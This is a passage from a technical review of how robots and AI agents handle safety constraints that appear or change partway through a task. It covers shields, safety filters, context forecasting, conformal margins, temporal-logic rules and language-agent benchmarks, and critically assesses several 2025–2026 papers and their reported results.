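With $N=0$, the agent was still circling in the same few cells after 30 steps. With $N=1$, it found a way around. The retrained agent took 0.72 seconds per step even without a shield, so planning added about 0.4 seconds per step at $N=1$ and 1 second at $N=2$. Even a 0.4-second delay would be long for a robot moving at 2 m/s, and this grid has at most 49 cells.

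A second test relaxes the constraint partway through, which is easier to handle. A gate that was open in training stays closed until the third time step and then opens. The agent with the predictive shield started on a detour, turned back when the gate opened, and arrived four steps earlier than a retrained agent that took the whole detour. The agent whose shield can only stop it did slightly better still, because it was waiting at the gate. If the gate had opened at step seven or later, the detour would have been the better choice.

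Jin and colleagues' method guarantees safety if someone supplies a correct safety model and a fallback controller, and if the agent starts in a state that the controller can handle. A constraint that appears directly in front of the agent can violate the last condition. Moving obstacles also make planning harder. An obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of the grid.

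### New constraints for generative robot policies

Some robot policies turn random noise into a short sequence of movements, so they can produce several ways of doing a task in the same scene. These generative policies usually learn by imitating demonstrations instead of from rewards, but a constraint absent from their training poses the same problem. Choosing at random helped little in the two-corridor example because the robot did not know which corridor had closed, but a program that checks the proposed movements against the new constraint can pick an alternative that complies.

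The simplest method, rejection, draws new movements until one complies, which can take a very long time if few do. Projection replaces the first movement drawn with the nearest one that complies. This is fast, but the result may be a movement the policy would never produce, and it may no longer accomplish the task.

Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026), in *CS-Pi*, combine the two. Their program projects a draw onto the permitted movements, mixes noise into the result, and runs the policy again from that partly noisy starting point. It repeats this until a draw complies. If projection moved the draw by a distance $\delta$, the projected movement keeps a weight of

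$$n = \frac{k}{k+\delta}$$

in the mixture, where $k$ is a constant. At $k=50$, a correction of 5 units leaves 91% of the projected movement and adds 9% noise, while a correction of 50 units leaves half. A large correction thus gives the policy room to switch to a different approach, such as passing an obstacle on the other side.

They tested this on a simulated arm that moves a cube from a shelf to a table, with obstacles that were absent from training but present from the start of each of the 150 test tasks. "Guidance" in the table is a common method that nudges the policy away from obstacles while it generates a movement.

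| Method | Collided | Reached the cube | Finished without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 80.0% | 75.3% | 3.3% |
| Guidance | 0.7% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Rejection, up to 100 draws | 38.7% | 68.0% | 34.7% |
| Projection | 6.0% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| CS-Pi | 3.3% | 84.7% | 81.3% |

Guidance had the fewest collisions, but it often moved the arm away from the cube as well as from the obstacles. Rejection needed about 32 times as many network evaluations as CS-Pi.

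On a real arm, CS-Pi finished safely in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 8 for projection and 2 for the policy alone, so its lead over projection could be due to chance. CS-Pi took 0.143 seconds per step, about twice as long as the policy alone. Cameras located the obstacles once per trial, and nothing in the scene moved afterward. Bhattacharya and colleagues have no proof that the repeated draws will reach a permitted movement. If they don't, CS-Pi can fall back on projection. CS-Pi also considers only one short sequence at a time, so it can choose a path that complies now but leads to a dead end.

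Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026), in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies*, present INSPO, which changes the policy's noise input instead of altering the movement directly. It adjusts a set of noise inputs in parallel until one makes the policy produce a movement that satisfies the constraint. Because the policy produces every candidate, the result should still be a sensible way to do the task. The policies need only one network evaluation per movement, so the search is fast enough to repeat during a run.

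The next table covers three simulated tasks with 50 test episodes each: pushing a T-shaped block past fixed obstacles, carrying a can upright past a moving obstacle, and a set of ten tasks for a policy that follows written instructions. The first number is the share of episodes with a violation. The second is the success rate, or for the block task, an average score out of 100. An episode with a violation counts as a failure.

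| Method | Block | Can | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 76% / 15 | 94% / 6 | 92% / 8 |
| Best of 32 draws | 54% / 29 | 86% / 12 | 94% / 6 |
| Projection | 28% / 47 | 8% / 90 | 14% / 60 |
| INSPO, 16 noise inputs | 0% / 66 | 2% / 86 | 6% / 80 |

Projection did well with the can but poorly with the block, where small changes to the arm's path disrupt the contact. The positions it planned satisfied the constraint but often lay right at the constraint's edge, and the arm did not follow them exactly. Guidance with 100 network evaluations performed almost as well as INSPO on the first two tasks, but took about a second per control step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for INSPO. INSPO needed nearly half a second per step with the instruction-following policy.

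The constraint begins to matter only partway through the episode, when the moving obstacle crosses the can's usual path. It is not a new rule, because the requirement to avoid the obstacle applies from the start. On a real arm with a fixed obstacle, INSPO succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and collided in the other 2, while the policy alone succeeded in 2.

INSPO can choose only among behaviors that the policy has learned. If the policy learned a single route and that route is closed, INSPO cannot find another. Chen and colleagues note that the robot needs a separate fail-safe when no learned behavior satisfies the new constraint.

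### Training with the filter or adding it later

Engineers can add a filter to a finished policy or keep it on during training, so that the policy learns to work with the filter's corrections. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches using a simulated drone in narrow mazes. The drone's policy imitates an expert planner that has a map, but the policy itself receives 32 laser distance readings, the drone's speed, and a waypoint and reference speed from a route planner.

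Every 0.1 seconds, the filter calculates an ellipse of accelerations that keep the drone within a safe section of the corridor. If the policy proposes an acceleration outside the ellipse, the filter runs a fixed ten rounds of arithmetic to find one inside it that is close to the proposal. The result of every round is inside the ellipse, so the filter can stop after a set time. Training can also trace how each network weight affects the corrected acceleration and adjust the weights accordingly.

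The researchers trained policies on three amounts of data, using three training seeds for each amount. They flew each policy from six starting points in each of six unfamiliar mazes, for a total of 108 flights per amount of data. The table shows how many flights reached the goal, with the number that hit a wall in brackets; the rest ran out of time.

| Expert examples | Trained with filter, filter on | Trained with filter, filter off | Trained without, filter added | Trained without, no filter |
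|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 (0) | 78 (6) | 60 (0) | 90 (0) |
| 20,000 | 90 (0) | 54 (0) | 102 (0) | 102 − 12 = 90 (0) |
| About 83,000 | 96 (0) | 72 (0) | 102 (0) | 102 (0) |

With 20,000 examples, the policy reached the goal 12 more times with an added filter than without one. With 10,000 examples, adding the filter reduced arrivals from 90 to 60, although the unfiltered policy had not hit any walls in these mazes. The policy that trained with the filter reached the goal 102 times.

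Every count in the table is a multiple of six, the number of starting points per maze, which suggests that the starting point hardly affected the outcome. If so, each cell contains only 18 independent results, one for each combination of maze and seed. With 10,000 examples, training with the filter succeeds in 17 of the 18 combinations and adding it later succeeds in 10, which is probably a real difference. With more data, the counts are 15 against 17 and 16 against 17, and chance could easily explain those differences.

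The lost flights show how a filter added later can stall a task. At one narrow bend, the correction stopped the drone. Its laser readings and waypoint then stayed the same, so the policy kept outputting the same acceleration and the filter kept reducing it to zero. The policy that had trained with the filter output a slightly different sideways acceleration there, which left enough forward acceleration after the correction to keep the drone moving.

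Training with the filter also made the policy depend on it. With the filter off, these policies reached fewer goals at every amount of training data, and one hit a wall in six flights. Policies trained without the filter were safer on their own, but in 72 further mazes, the one trained on the least data still hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. Adding the filter prevented all 18 collisions but reduced arrivals overall.

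Findeisen and colleagues did not introduce a new constraint in these flights. The ellipse changes as the drone moves through the maze, but the walls stay where the map shows them. The filter's guarantee also assumes that the drone moves as the model predicts, and in some flights a gust of wind pushed the drone out of the safe section. Closing a section of corridor could also leave the drone outside the safe section, even if the drone had not moved. A policy trained with the filter would then face corrections it had not practised with, unless sections had also closed at random moments during training.

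## When the agent is not told

Suppose the hospital closes metres seven to nine without updating the robot's map, and nothing else in the corridor changes. The robot receives the same input as it would in an open corridor, so it is just as likely to enter the closed floor. If it drives through metre seven in 95% of ordinary deliveries, it also does so in 95% of deliveries with a hidden closure. It can reliably prevent the first violation only by staying off that floor in every delivery.

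The robot may not learn anything from the violation either. In training, a simulator signals when a step violates a constraint. On a hospital floor, the robot will take the same route next time unless a person objects or a sensor registers the violation.

An agent can do better if something reveals the constraint earlier. Other robots may turn back, or people may start walking close to the wall. If cleaners mop the corridor every evening at six, the robot can predict the closure from the time of day. If a spill causes the closure, the robot may also be able to detect its wheels slipping.

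### Detection delay and false alarms

If a robot on closed floor takes $k$ steps to detect the violation, the delay adds at most $k$ steps of violation, and fewer if the robot would have reached open floor sooner anyway. Faster detection usually means acting on weaker evidence, which causes more false alarms.

Suppose a sensor checks at every step whether people nearby seem to be avoiding the floor. It reports avoidance 80% of the time when the floor is closed and 10% of the time when it is open, and each report is independent of the others. The robot can raise an alarm after one such report or wait for several in a row.

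| Reports in a row | Average steps until the alarm, floor closed | 12-step deliveries with a false alarm, floor open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 72% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 10% |
| 3 | 4.8 | 1% |

The best number of reports to wait for depends on how common closures are. Suppose a false alarm causes a three-step detour, the hospital considers one step on closed floor as bad as ten steps of delay, and the closed stretch is long enough that the robot is still on it when the alarm comes. If 1% of deliveries encounter a closure, waiting for three reports is best, with an average loss of 0.50 steps per delivery, compared with 0.57 for two. If 10% do, waiting for two is best, with an average loss of 3.1 steps, compared with 4.8 for three.

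### Inferring and forecasting the conditions

In three papers from 2026, Tomashevskiy tries to avoid the delay by estimating the agent's current conditions (the context), forecasting the next ones, and tightening the constraints before the new conditions arrive. He is the only author of all three papers, although his first name appears as Timofey, Timothy and Tim. All three also use the same simulated task, in which a car merges onto a highway, so they do not independently confirm one another. Only the traffic and sensing conditions change in this task, while the goal of avoiding collisions stays the same.

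#### LILAC+

LILAC+ is a layer of adjustable constraints around a learning agent. When it forecasts denser traffic, it requires larger gaps between cars. It also compares how fast the context is about to change with how fast the agent can adapt:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{forecast speed of change}}{\text{speed of change the agent can handle}}.$$

The denominator comes from the largest recent change after which the layer found permitted actions again without using its emergency fallback. When $\rho$ exceeds 1, LILAC+ tightens the constraints further.

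Finally, it sets a limit for the next step by dividing the remaining budget among the remaining steps, with a smaller share when the forecast risk is high. This suits graded costs, such as an estimated collision risk, better than all-or-nothing ones. The warehouse robot with 3 units left for 600 steps would get a limit of 0.005 per step. Blocking an aisle uses up a full unit, so the robot could never use those 3 units.

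In the main test, traffic and sensing conditions changed during the evaluation. The table gives averages over 30 runs, with violations counted in time steps.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations. LILAC+, which adjusts its constraints to the current conditions, removed two thirds of the rest but earned 8% less reward than the agent with fixed constraints. However, its detector reads those conditions directly from the simulator, so the agent is in effect told about every change. The test is evidence that adjusting constraints to known conditions reduces violations, but it doesn't show that the agent can infer the conditions itself.

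#### Adjustment speed as a constraint

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, does infer the context. One network compresses the car's recent moves and their results into a list of numbers, and another forecasts that list ten updates ahead. The distance between the current list and the forecast is the adaptation demand $A$. The capacity $C$ comes from past demands after which the agent kept its violation rate below a chosen level for the next 1,000 steps. With $\rho = A/C$, a shield permits only actions whose predicted risk is at most

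$$\theta = \theta_0 - \lambda\max(0,\rho-1).$$

If $\theta_0 = 0.3$, $\lambda = 0.2$, $A = 0.6$ and $C = 0.4$, then $\rho$ is 1.5 and the risk threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2. A second mechanism subtracts a penalty for risky actions from the reward during training.

The method sets $C$ at a high quantile of the sizes of the changes from which the agent recovered, and ignores the changes from which it did not. Suppose the agent recovered from all 20 changes of size 0.2 but from only 10 of 20 changes of size 0.4. The 90th percentile of the recoveries is 0.4, so the shield would treat changes of that size as manageable even though the agent failed to recover from half of them.

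In the driving test, the agent trained for 20,000 steps, and at every step the traffic conditions had a 50% chance of switching without an announcement. The table shows the share of steps with a violation, averaged over ten training runs.

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.90% | 6.98% | 8.40% |
| Training penalty only | 5.60% | 5.98% | 4.15% |
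| Shield only | 5.10% | 3.08% | 3.35% |
| Both | 4.40% | 4.02% | 5.35% |

Measuring from the onset of a change is informative only if the agent has time to recover before the next change. Here, the first 1,000 steps after a switch contain about 500 further switches. Without a safety mechanism, the early and late violation rates are almost equal, which suggests that the early window doesn't isolate the response to a single change. In that window, the combined version also beats the shield alone by only about one standard error.

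The last column is also doubtful. In the second and third rows, the violation rate for the worst 1,000-step stretch is lower than the average for other stretches of that length, which is impossible within the same run. The columns must therefore come from different data or use different definitions from those in the paper. Tomashevskiy also notes that the evaluation lacks a complete analysis of task performance, so slower driving could explain some of the improvement.

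#### Allowing for errors in the forecast

In one experiment from the forecasting paper described earlier, Tomashevskiy added the components of his method one at a time. The agent had to infer traffic conditions, which had a 30% chance of changing between episodes but never changed during an episode.

| Version | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 17.52% |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% |
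| Constraint based on the current context | 2.74% |
| Forecast added | 2.03% |
| Margin for forecast errors added | 0.21% |

Allowing for errors in the forecast helped much more than the forecast itself. The full method also had the highest reward, but the comparison used only three training seeds. It is harder to judge how well the method transfers to other road layouts, because the collision rates listed for a different highway layout exactly match the averages for the merging task.

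The paper's safety guarantee covers a short horizon. Suppose the forecast range has a 5% chance of missing the true context, and the clearance from other cars has a 1% chance at each step of falling below its predicted minimum. If the car always finds an action that passes the check, its chance of keeping its safety margin for the next ten steps is at least 100% − 5% − 10 × 1% = 85%. Over 100 steps, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 150% on the chance of failure, which is no guarantee.

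### A bound that assumes gradual change

The adjustment-speed paper includes a bound on the probability of a violation after the context changes:

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le \alpha + L\Delta.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability before the change, $\Delta$ is the size of the context shift, and $L$ measures how sensitive violations are to the context. If $\alpha = 0.02$, $L = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the probability after the change is at most $0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.07$.

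The proof assumes that a small shift in context changes transition probabilities and costs by only a proportionally small amount. A sudden closure breaks this assumption. Suppose the context is a moisture reading between 0 and 1, and the hospital closes a stretch of floor when the reading reaches 0.5. If the robot is on that stretch when the reading rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its cost jumps from 0 to 1. With $L = 0.5$, the bound is 0.03, even though the robot is certain to violate the constraint.

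No finite $L$ makes the bound hold in every case. This jump requires an $L$ of at least $0.98/0.02 = 49$, and a rise in the reading from 0.499 to 0.501 requires at least 490. The required value grows without limit as the rise shrinks. An engineer could instead describe the floor as 0 when open and 1 when closed. Then $L = 0.98$ is enough, but the bound equals 1 and provides no information.

The bound can still hold on average when a boundary moves gradually. If the robot is equally likely to be anywhere in the 12-metre corridor and a closed stretch grows by 0.1 m, the robot has only a 0.8% chance of being in the added strip.

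An agent that uses this method also has to estimate the context shift. The network that estimates the context learns by predicting how the car and the traffic will move, and it does not take costs as input. If the hospital closes an area of floor without changing how the robot moves across it, the network's predictions remain just as accurate, so the estimated context does not change and the shield does not tighten. LILAC+ does record costs, so a detector could use them to respond, but only after the first violation.

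### Margins based on recent errors

The margin for forecast errors in the driving experiment comes from *conformal prediction*, a method that uses a model's past errors to estimate how large the next one might be. Suppose a robot has recorded 99 errors in predicting its next position. There is at least a 98% chance that the next error will be no larger than the 98th smallest, as long as the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A sudden change violates this condition because the errors after it can be much larger. Adaptive versions therefore widen the margin each time an error exceeds it and narrow it slightly each time one does not.

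#### A shield that learns the dynamics

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, combine such a margin with a quick estimate of the environment's dynamics. Before training the agent, they train a set of basic functions that predict how the robot moves. At run time, the software only has to find the weighted combination of those functions that best matches the robot's recent movements. In a simplified case, one function describes a wheel that grips and another describes a wheel that slides, and a spill shifts the weight from the first to the second. The agent's policy receives these weights as input.

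When the robot is near a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts the clearance after each one. It then subtracts the conformal margin twice, once for the error in the robot's position and once for the error in the hazard's. If the predicted clearance is 0.10 m, a margin of 0.03 m leaves 0.04 m and the action passes, but a margin of 0.06 m leaves −0.02 m and the action fails. If every action fails, the shield picks the one with the most remaining clearance.

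Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most $\delta + \varepsilon(1-\delta)$. Here $\delta$ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the margin, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of steps in which no action passes. If $\delta$ = 2% and $\varepsilon$ = 10%, the limit is 11.8%. The shield typically checks only one or two steps ahead, so it may detect too late that a fast robot cannot stop, which increases $\varepsilon$.

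The researchers tested the shield on simulated robots in Safety Gymnasium. They drew values for gravity, friction, mass and other properties at the start of each episode, then kept them fixed without telling the agent. The tests used values outside the training range and more obstacles, but the definition of a violation stayed the same. Combined with a training method that discourages risky actions, the shield balanced reward and safety well compared with six algorithms that received the true values. The shield modestly increased the time per episode, from 3.94 to 5.05 seconds in one car task.

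However, the shield runs without its conformal margin for the first 100 steps of every episode while it collects errors, and the delivery robot would arrive long before those steps were over. If a spill happened in the middle of a longer episode, the margin would be based mostly on errors from dry floor. The shield also needs to be given the rule, so it could adapt to the slippery floor but would not detect a hidden closure.

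#### Switching to a cautious policy

Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, use the margin to choose between two policies. One trained to drive fast and avoid collisions, and the other only to avoid collisions. A network forecasts how close the nearest car will be three steps later, on a scale where higher numbers mean more danger. If the forecast plus the margin $q$ reaches a threshold, the cautious policy takes over. In its basic form, the margin changes after each forecast according to

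$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta(e_t - \delta),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, a miss raises $q$ by 0.09 and every other forecast lowers it by 0.01. If a sudden change requires the margin to grow from 0.1 to 0.5, this takes at least five misses, which is another form of detection delay.

With these settings, if errors never exceed 1, the share of misses over any $W$ steps is at most $0.1 + 11/W$. The bound is 11.1% over 1,000 steps, but more than 100% over the 12 steps of a delivery. It applies to forecast errors, not to collisions.

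The agents trained at speeds between 20 and 30 m/s on a simulated highway. The researchers then raised the maximum speed for entire test runs, without telling the agents or changing the collision rule. Each run ended at a collision or after 40 seconds. The table gives the average duration and speed.

| Agent | Up to 30 m/s | Up to 40 m/s | Up to 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | 33.6 s, 29.0 m/s | 19.4 s, 35.1 m/s | 13.3 s, 36.0 m/s |
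| Single policy with the margin as input | 32.2 s, 29.4 m/s | 25.0 s, 32.1 m/s | 20.1 s, 34.0 m/s |
| Switching | 38.7 s, 24.2 m/s | 37.8 s, 23.9 m/s | 34.9 s, 25.3 m/s |

Some of the benefit of switching comes from driving more slowly. But in another comparison, with speeds up to 40 m/s, the switching agent drove faster than agents that measured uncertainty in other ways, at the same collision frequency. The single policy did worse even though it received the same margin. Huang and colleagues suspect that the margin was always small in training, so the policy never learned what to do when it was large. The switching rule was written by hand and did not have to learn this.

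On a real four-legged robot, a network predicted when the camera system would lose track of the robot's position, so that the robot could slow down. The network gave so many false alarms that the researchers added a rule to identify them and speed the robot up again.

### Updating the policy after the change

An agent could also keep training after the change. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) measured how many steps such agents need before their performance settles again. In several of his experiments, the change came without announcement after 5 or 10 million training steps.

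Many of the changes affected dynamics, such as which key opens a door or how long a simulated walker's thighs are. The change closest to a new constraint makes harmless lava in a grid harmful partway through training, though the harm is part of the reward rather than a separate constraint. The lava looks the same, so an agent has to enter it to discover the change.

Balloch compared PPO with two agents that learn a model of their environment and train their policies partly on simulated experience. DreamerV2 uses a neural network as its model, while his own WorldCloner uses explicit rules. Both recovered fully from the lava change at about the same time. PPO was slower and did not reach the best performance. The rankings differed for other changes. DreamerV2 adapted first when the key changed, but it never found the new shortcut when harmful lava became safe.

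WorldCloner can correct its model after a single surprising step. If the outcome contradicts a rule, it splits that rule and adds a new one for the unexpected case. But the policy still has to practise with the corrected model, which the experiments measure over many episodes. A network that trains only on new experience can also lose earlier skills, so learning about one closure might make the robot worse elsewhere.

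Retraining is therefore too slow for one short episode, but smaller updates can take effect much sooner. If a sensor registers the first violation at metre seven, the software can immediately mark that spot as forbidden in a safety filter. The software must still estimate how far the closure extends. The robot may violate the rule again at metres eight and nine if only metre seven is marked, but marking the rest of the corridor may make it turn back when only three metres were closed.

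## Rules given in logic or in words during a task

A map can describe a closed stretch of floor, but some rules concern the order of events. A robot may have to collect a signature before it enters the ward, or report to a nurse after every alarm. Whether an action complies then depends on what happened earlier. Engineers can write such rules in formal logic, and people can give them to language-model agents in ordinary words.

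### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds rules from statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is at the ward". It combines them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and operators that refer to time.

| Formula | Meaning | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| F a | a is true now or at some later step | F ward: the robot reaches the ward |
| G a | a is true now and at every later step | G ¬closed: the robot never drives on closed floor |
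| a U b | b becomes true at some step, and a is true until then | ¬door U approval: the robot stays away from the door until it has approval |

"Eventually reach the ward and never enter the closed zone" becomes

$$F\,\text{ward} \ \land\ G\,\lnot\text{closed}.$$

A program can translate such a formula into an automaton, a list of states with rules for moving between them. The automaton for this formula needs three states:

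| Current state | Robot on closed floor | Robot at the ward | Robot elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under way | Failed | Arrived | Under way |
| Arrived | Failed | Arrived | Arrived |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) uses Büchi automata, which also work for tasks that never end. A run satisfies the formula if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. Here the accepting state is "Arrived", and a robot that reaches the ward stays in that state forever if it keeps off closed floor.

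The agent needs the automaton's current state as an input for the same reason it needs its remaining budget under a cost limit. Two robots at metre six may have different duties because only one has a signature.

The rule "¬closed U ward" ends when the robot reaches the ward, so the robot may then drive back across the closed floor. "Eventually" (F) sets no deadline, so a robot that has not yet reported an alarm has not broken the rule "G (alarm → F report)". The hospital has to add a time limit to make lateness a violation.

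### When the rule arrives late

A linear temporal logic (LTL) formula normally applies from the first step of an episode. If it is given at step six, someone must decide whether it covers only later steps and whether earlier progress counts toward satisfying it.

Suppose the robot collected a signature at metre three, drove over metre four, and is now at metre six. The hospital sends a new rule that the robot must obtain a signature, reach the ward, and never drive on metre four. The only way back to the desk where the robot got its signature is across metre four.

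| How the hospital applies the rule | Prohibition | Signature | Can the robot comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the whole episode | Already broken | Counts | No |
| To later steps only | Not broken | Does not count | No, it would have to cross metre four to get another |
| Prohibition to later steps, earlier progress kept | Not broken | Counts | Yes, by driving on to the ward |

The robot is in the same position in all three rows, but it can comply only in the last. So the unavoidable violation depends on how the hospital interprets its rule as well as on the state at onset.

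The choice determines the new automaton's starting state. The software starts the automaton in its usual first state if the rule applies only to later steps, and replays the robot's history through it if the rule applies to the whole episode. The compromise in the last row uses one automaton for the prohibition, which starts in its first state, and another for progress, which starts in the state reached by replaying the history.

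Replaying requires a record of the relevant events, which the software may not have kept if the old rule didn't depend on them. Earlier progress can also stop counting, as when a signature that authorized delivery under the old rule does not authorize it under the new one.

If the robot is already on the floor when it closes, a formula that covers the current step fails immediately, and the automaton stays in "Failed" whatever the robot does next. Leaving after one step then counts the same as staying for ten, so a separate cost is needed to distinguish avoidable violations from unavoidable ones.

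### One subgoal at a time

GenZ-LTL, the method in *One Subgoal at a Time*, follows formulas that were not in its training. A program searches from the automaton's current state for paths that lead to an accepting state and keep returning to it. Each possible next move on such a path gives a subgoal, made up of something to reach and a set of things to avoid. For the formula above, the first subgoal is to reach the ward while avoiding closed floor.

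A single constraint-conditioned policy acts on only the current subgoal of the formula. The test environment contains colored regions, and the robot senses its distance to each color in every direction. If the subgoal is to reach blue while avoiding green and yellow, the policy receives only two sets of distances, one to blue and one to the nearest forbidden region. If green is 3 m away in some direction and yellow is 1.2 m away, the second set gives 1.2 m for that direction. A newly forbidden color can therefore affect the policy's input at the next step without retraining.

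GenZ-LTL treats the things to avoid as a constraint separate from the reward. One network estimates the future reward $V_r$ for reaching the subgoal, and another estimates the worst future violation $V_h$. When several subgoals would advance the automaton, the agent picks the one with the highest value of

$$V_r - \lambda V_h,$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ depends on the state. If the agent takes much longer than it needed for subgoals in training, it switches to another. This helps when a subgoal turns out to be impossible. In one test, the agent could satisfy the formula by reaching either magenta or a place that was both blue and green, but no blue and green regions overlapped. Agents using earlier methods tended to get stuck near the blue and green regions, while GenZ-LTL could give up and go to magenta.

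The researchers compared GenZ-LTL with four earlier methods, using five training runs and 100 test episodes per run for each formula. On four long formulas in the colored-region environment, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 98% of episodes and violated the formula in 1%. DeepLTL, which gives the policy a whole sequence of upcoming subgoals, succeeded in 87% and violated the formula in 3%.

#### A wider benchmark

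The same four researchers later built *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 19 variants of their navigation tasks and a robot-arm task. They used it to compare the five methods on formulas like those in training and on longer, unfamiliar ones. The table shows the averages for the colored regions. As before, agents received the whole formula before the first step.

| Method | Success, familiar | Violation, familiar | Success, unfamiliar | Violation, unfamiliar |
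|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 21% | 4% | 40% |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 9% | 63% | 11% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 6% | 69% | 15% |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 9% | 71% | 13% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 1% | 96% | 1% |

GenZ-LTL has a large lead, although the same team designed the method and the benchmark. It leads because it divides the formula into subgoals of a kind that the policy has practised, whereas LTL2Action and RAD-embeddings give the policy a representation of the whole remaining task, which is unfamiliar to the policy when the formula is long. GenZ-LTL generalizes to new combinations of known regions, but the researchers list rules about entirely new kinds of region as an open problem.

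Some of the formulas add rules during an episode. In a grid of letters, each visit to "a" requires the agent to visit "b" and then "c" later, and forbids "d" until the agent has visited "e". GenZ-LTL agents violated formulas of this type in 1% of episodes, DeepLTL agents in 21% and GCRL-LTL agents in 47%. These rates also include visits to letters that are always forbidden, so they don't show how often agents violated the new prohibition alone.

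#### Replacing the formula partway through

For GenZ-LTL's policy, a triggered prohibition resembles a constraint announced mid-episode. The formula contains the prohibition from the start, but the policy's input shows it only when the automaton changes state. Training also includes such changes. Whenever the agent completes a subgoal, the program draws another one, often with different regions to avoid, and the episode continues.

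This practice resembles the random onsets described earlier more closely than training with one constraint per episode does. But the change always comes just after the agent reaches a region. A hospital may replace the formula while the robot is between regions and heading straight for a newly forbidden one. Training episodes also end at the first violation, so the agent never practices leaving a forbidden region.

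The experiments in both papers change the formula only between episodes. They show that an agent can follow an unfamiliar formula from the start of an episode. The six-step test described earlier could cover replacing the formula mid-episode if experimenters also stated which earlier progress counts.

### Users who change their requests

A language-model agent produces text, and software turns some of that text into actions such as clicking a link or running a program. Its rules usually arrive as text too. The agent has to interpret them and change its behavior itself, whereas in the robot experiments described earlier, software turned a spoken rule into a forbidden area for a safety filter.

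In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle changes to a request during a task. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on simulated websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. They split each original request into an initial message and a later one that adds a detail, corrects a mistake or withdraws a requirement. The two messages together have the same correct answer as the original request.

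The researchers first ran each agent on the initial message alone and counted its actions. They then replayed the same run, inserted the second message after 60% of the actions, and let the agent continue. The websites worked as before, and the agent could read the change, so this is an announced mid-episode change. The next table shows how often each agent completed the full request when the user added a detail. The percentages come from the paper's counts of successful tasks.

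| Model | Without the second message | With the second message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 8% | 22% |

Most successful agents finished within about ten actions of the message. Corrections depended on the message even more, because almost no agent could reach the right answer without it. The models are from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

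The comparison shows that the second message helps, but does not measure how much its late arrival hurts performance. An agent may fail because it handled the change badly or because it could not have done the task anyway. Giving the same agents the complete request at the first step would separate these explanations.

InterruptBench is also only partly a test of constraints. A new detail can restrict what the agent may do, but the benchmark scores only the final result and does not record violations along the way. Zou and colleagues chose messages that leave earlier progress valid, so the benchmark leaves out harder cases, such as a user forbidding purchases from a shop after the agent has already ordered from it.

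### Constraints that an agent discovers by breaking them

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests ten language models on 307 household tasks with hidden constraints and counts the violations. In one task, an agent has to remove wrinkles from a suit, but the house has no iron and the user worries about tools that produce high heat. At the difficulty level used in the main experiment, each task has about 20 constraints from the household and 22 from the user.

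The agent writes a complete plan, and other language models check it. If the plan breaks any constraints, a simulated user describes them and the agent tries again. The exchange ends when a plan satisfies every constraint, when the agent runs out of turns, or after two turns in a row that break no new constraint. A successful plan must also score at least 4 out of 5 for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety.

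The table shows five of the ten models. The last column counts how often each model broke a constraint the user had already described.

| Model | Success | Plan satisfied all constraints | Repeated violations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 89.6% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 61.9% | 85.3% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 42.4% | 67.8% | 1.33 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 34.5% | 91.2% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.4% | 82.4% | 0.86 |

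Gemini-3.1-Pro satisfied the constraints more often than GPT-5 but succeeded half as often, because many of its plans failed the quality check. Similarly, a robot can comply with its constraints by standing still but fail to complete its task.

The constraints apply from the start, and only the agent's information changes during the task. Once the user has described a constraint, the agent can avoid breaking it again. Across all ten models, agents still repeated about 0.8 violations per task. These violations were in proposed plans, so they harmed nobody. An agent that discovered the same constraints by acting might burn the suit before it received any feedback.

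In long tasks, an agent may also repeat a violation because software often condenses its history into a summary, which can omit the constraints. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) found violations in 0% of runs when the summary kept the constraints and 87% when it left them out.

### Training an agent for rules that change

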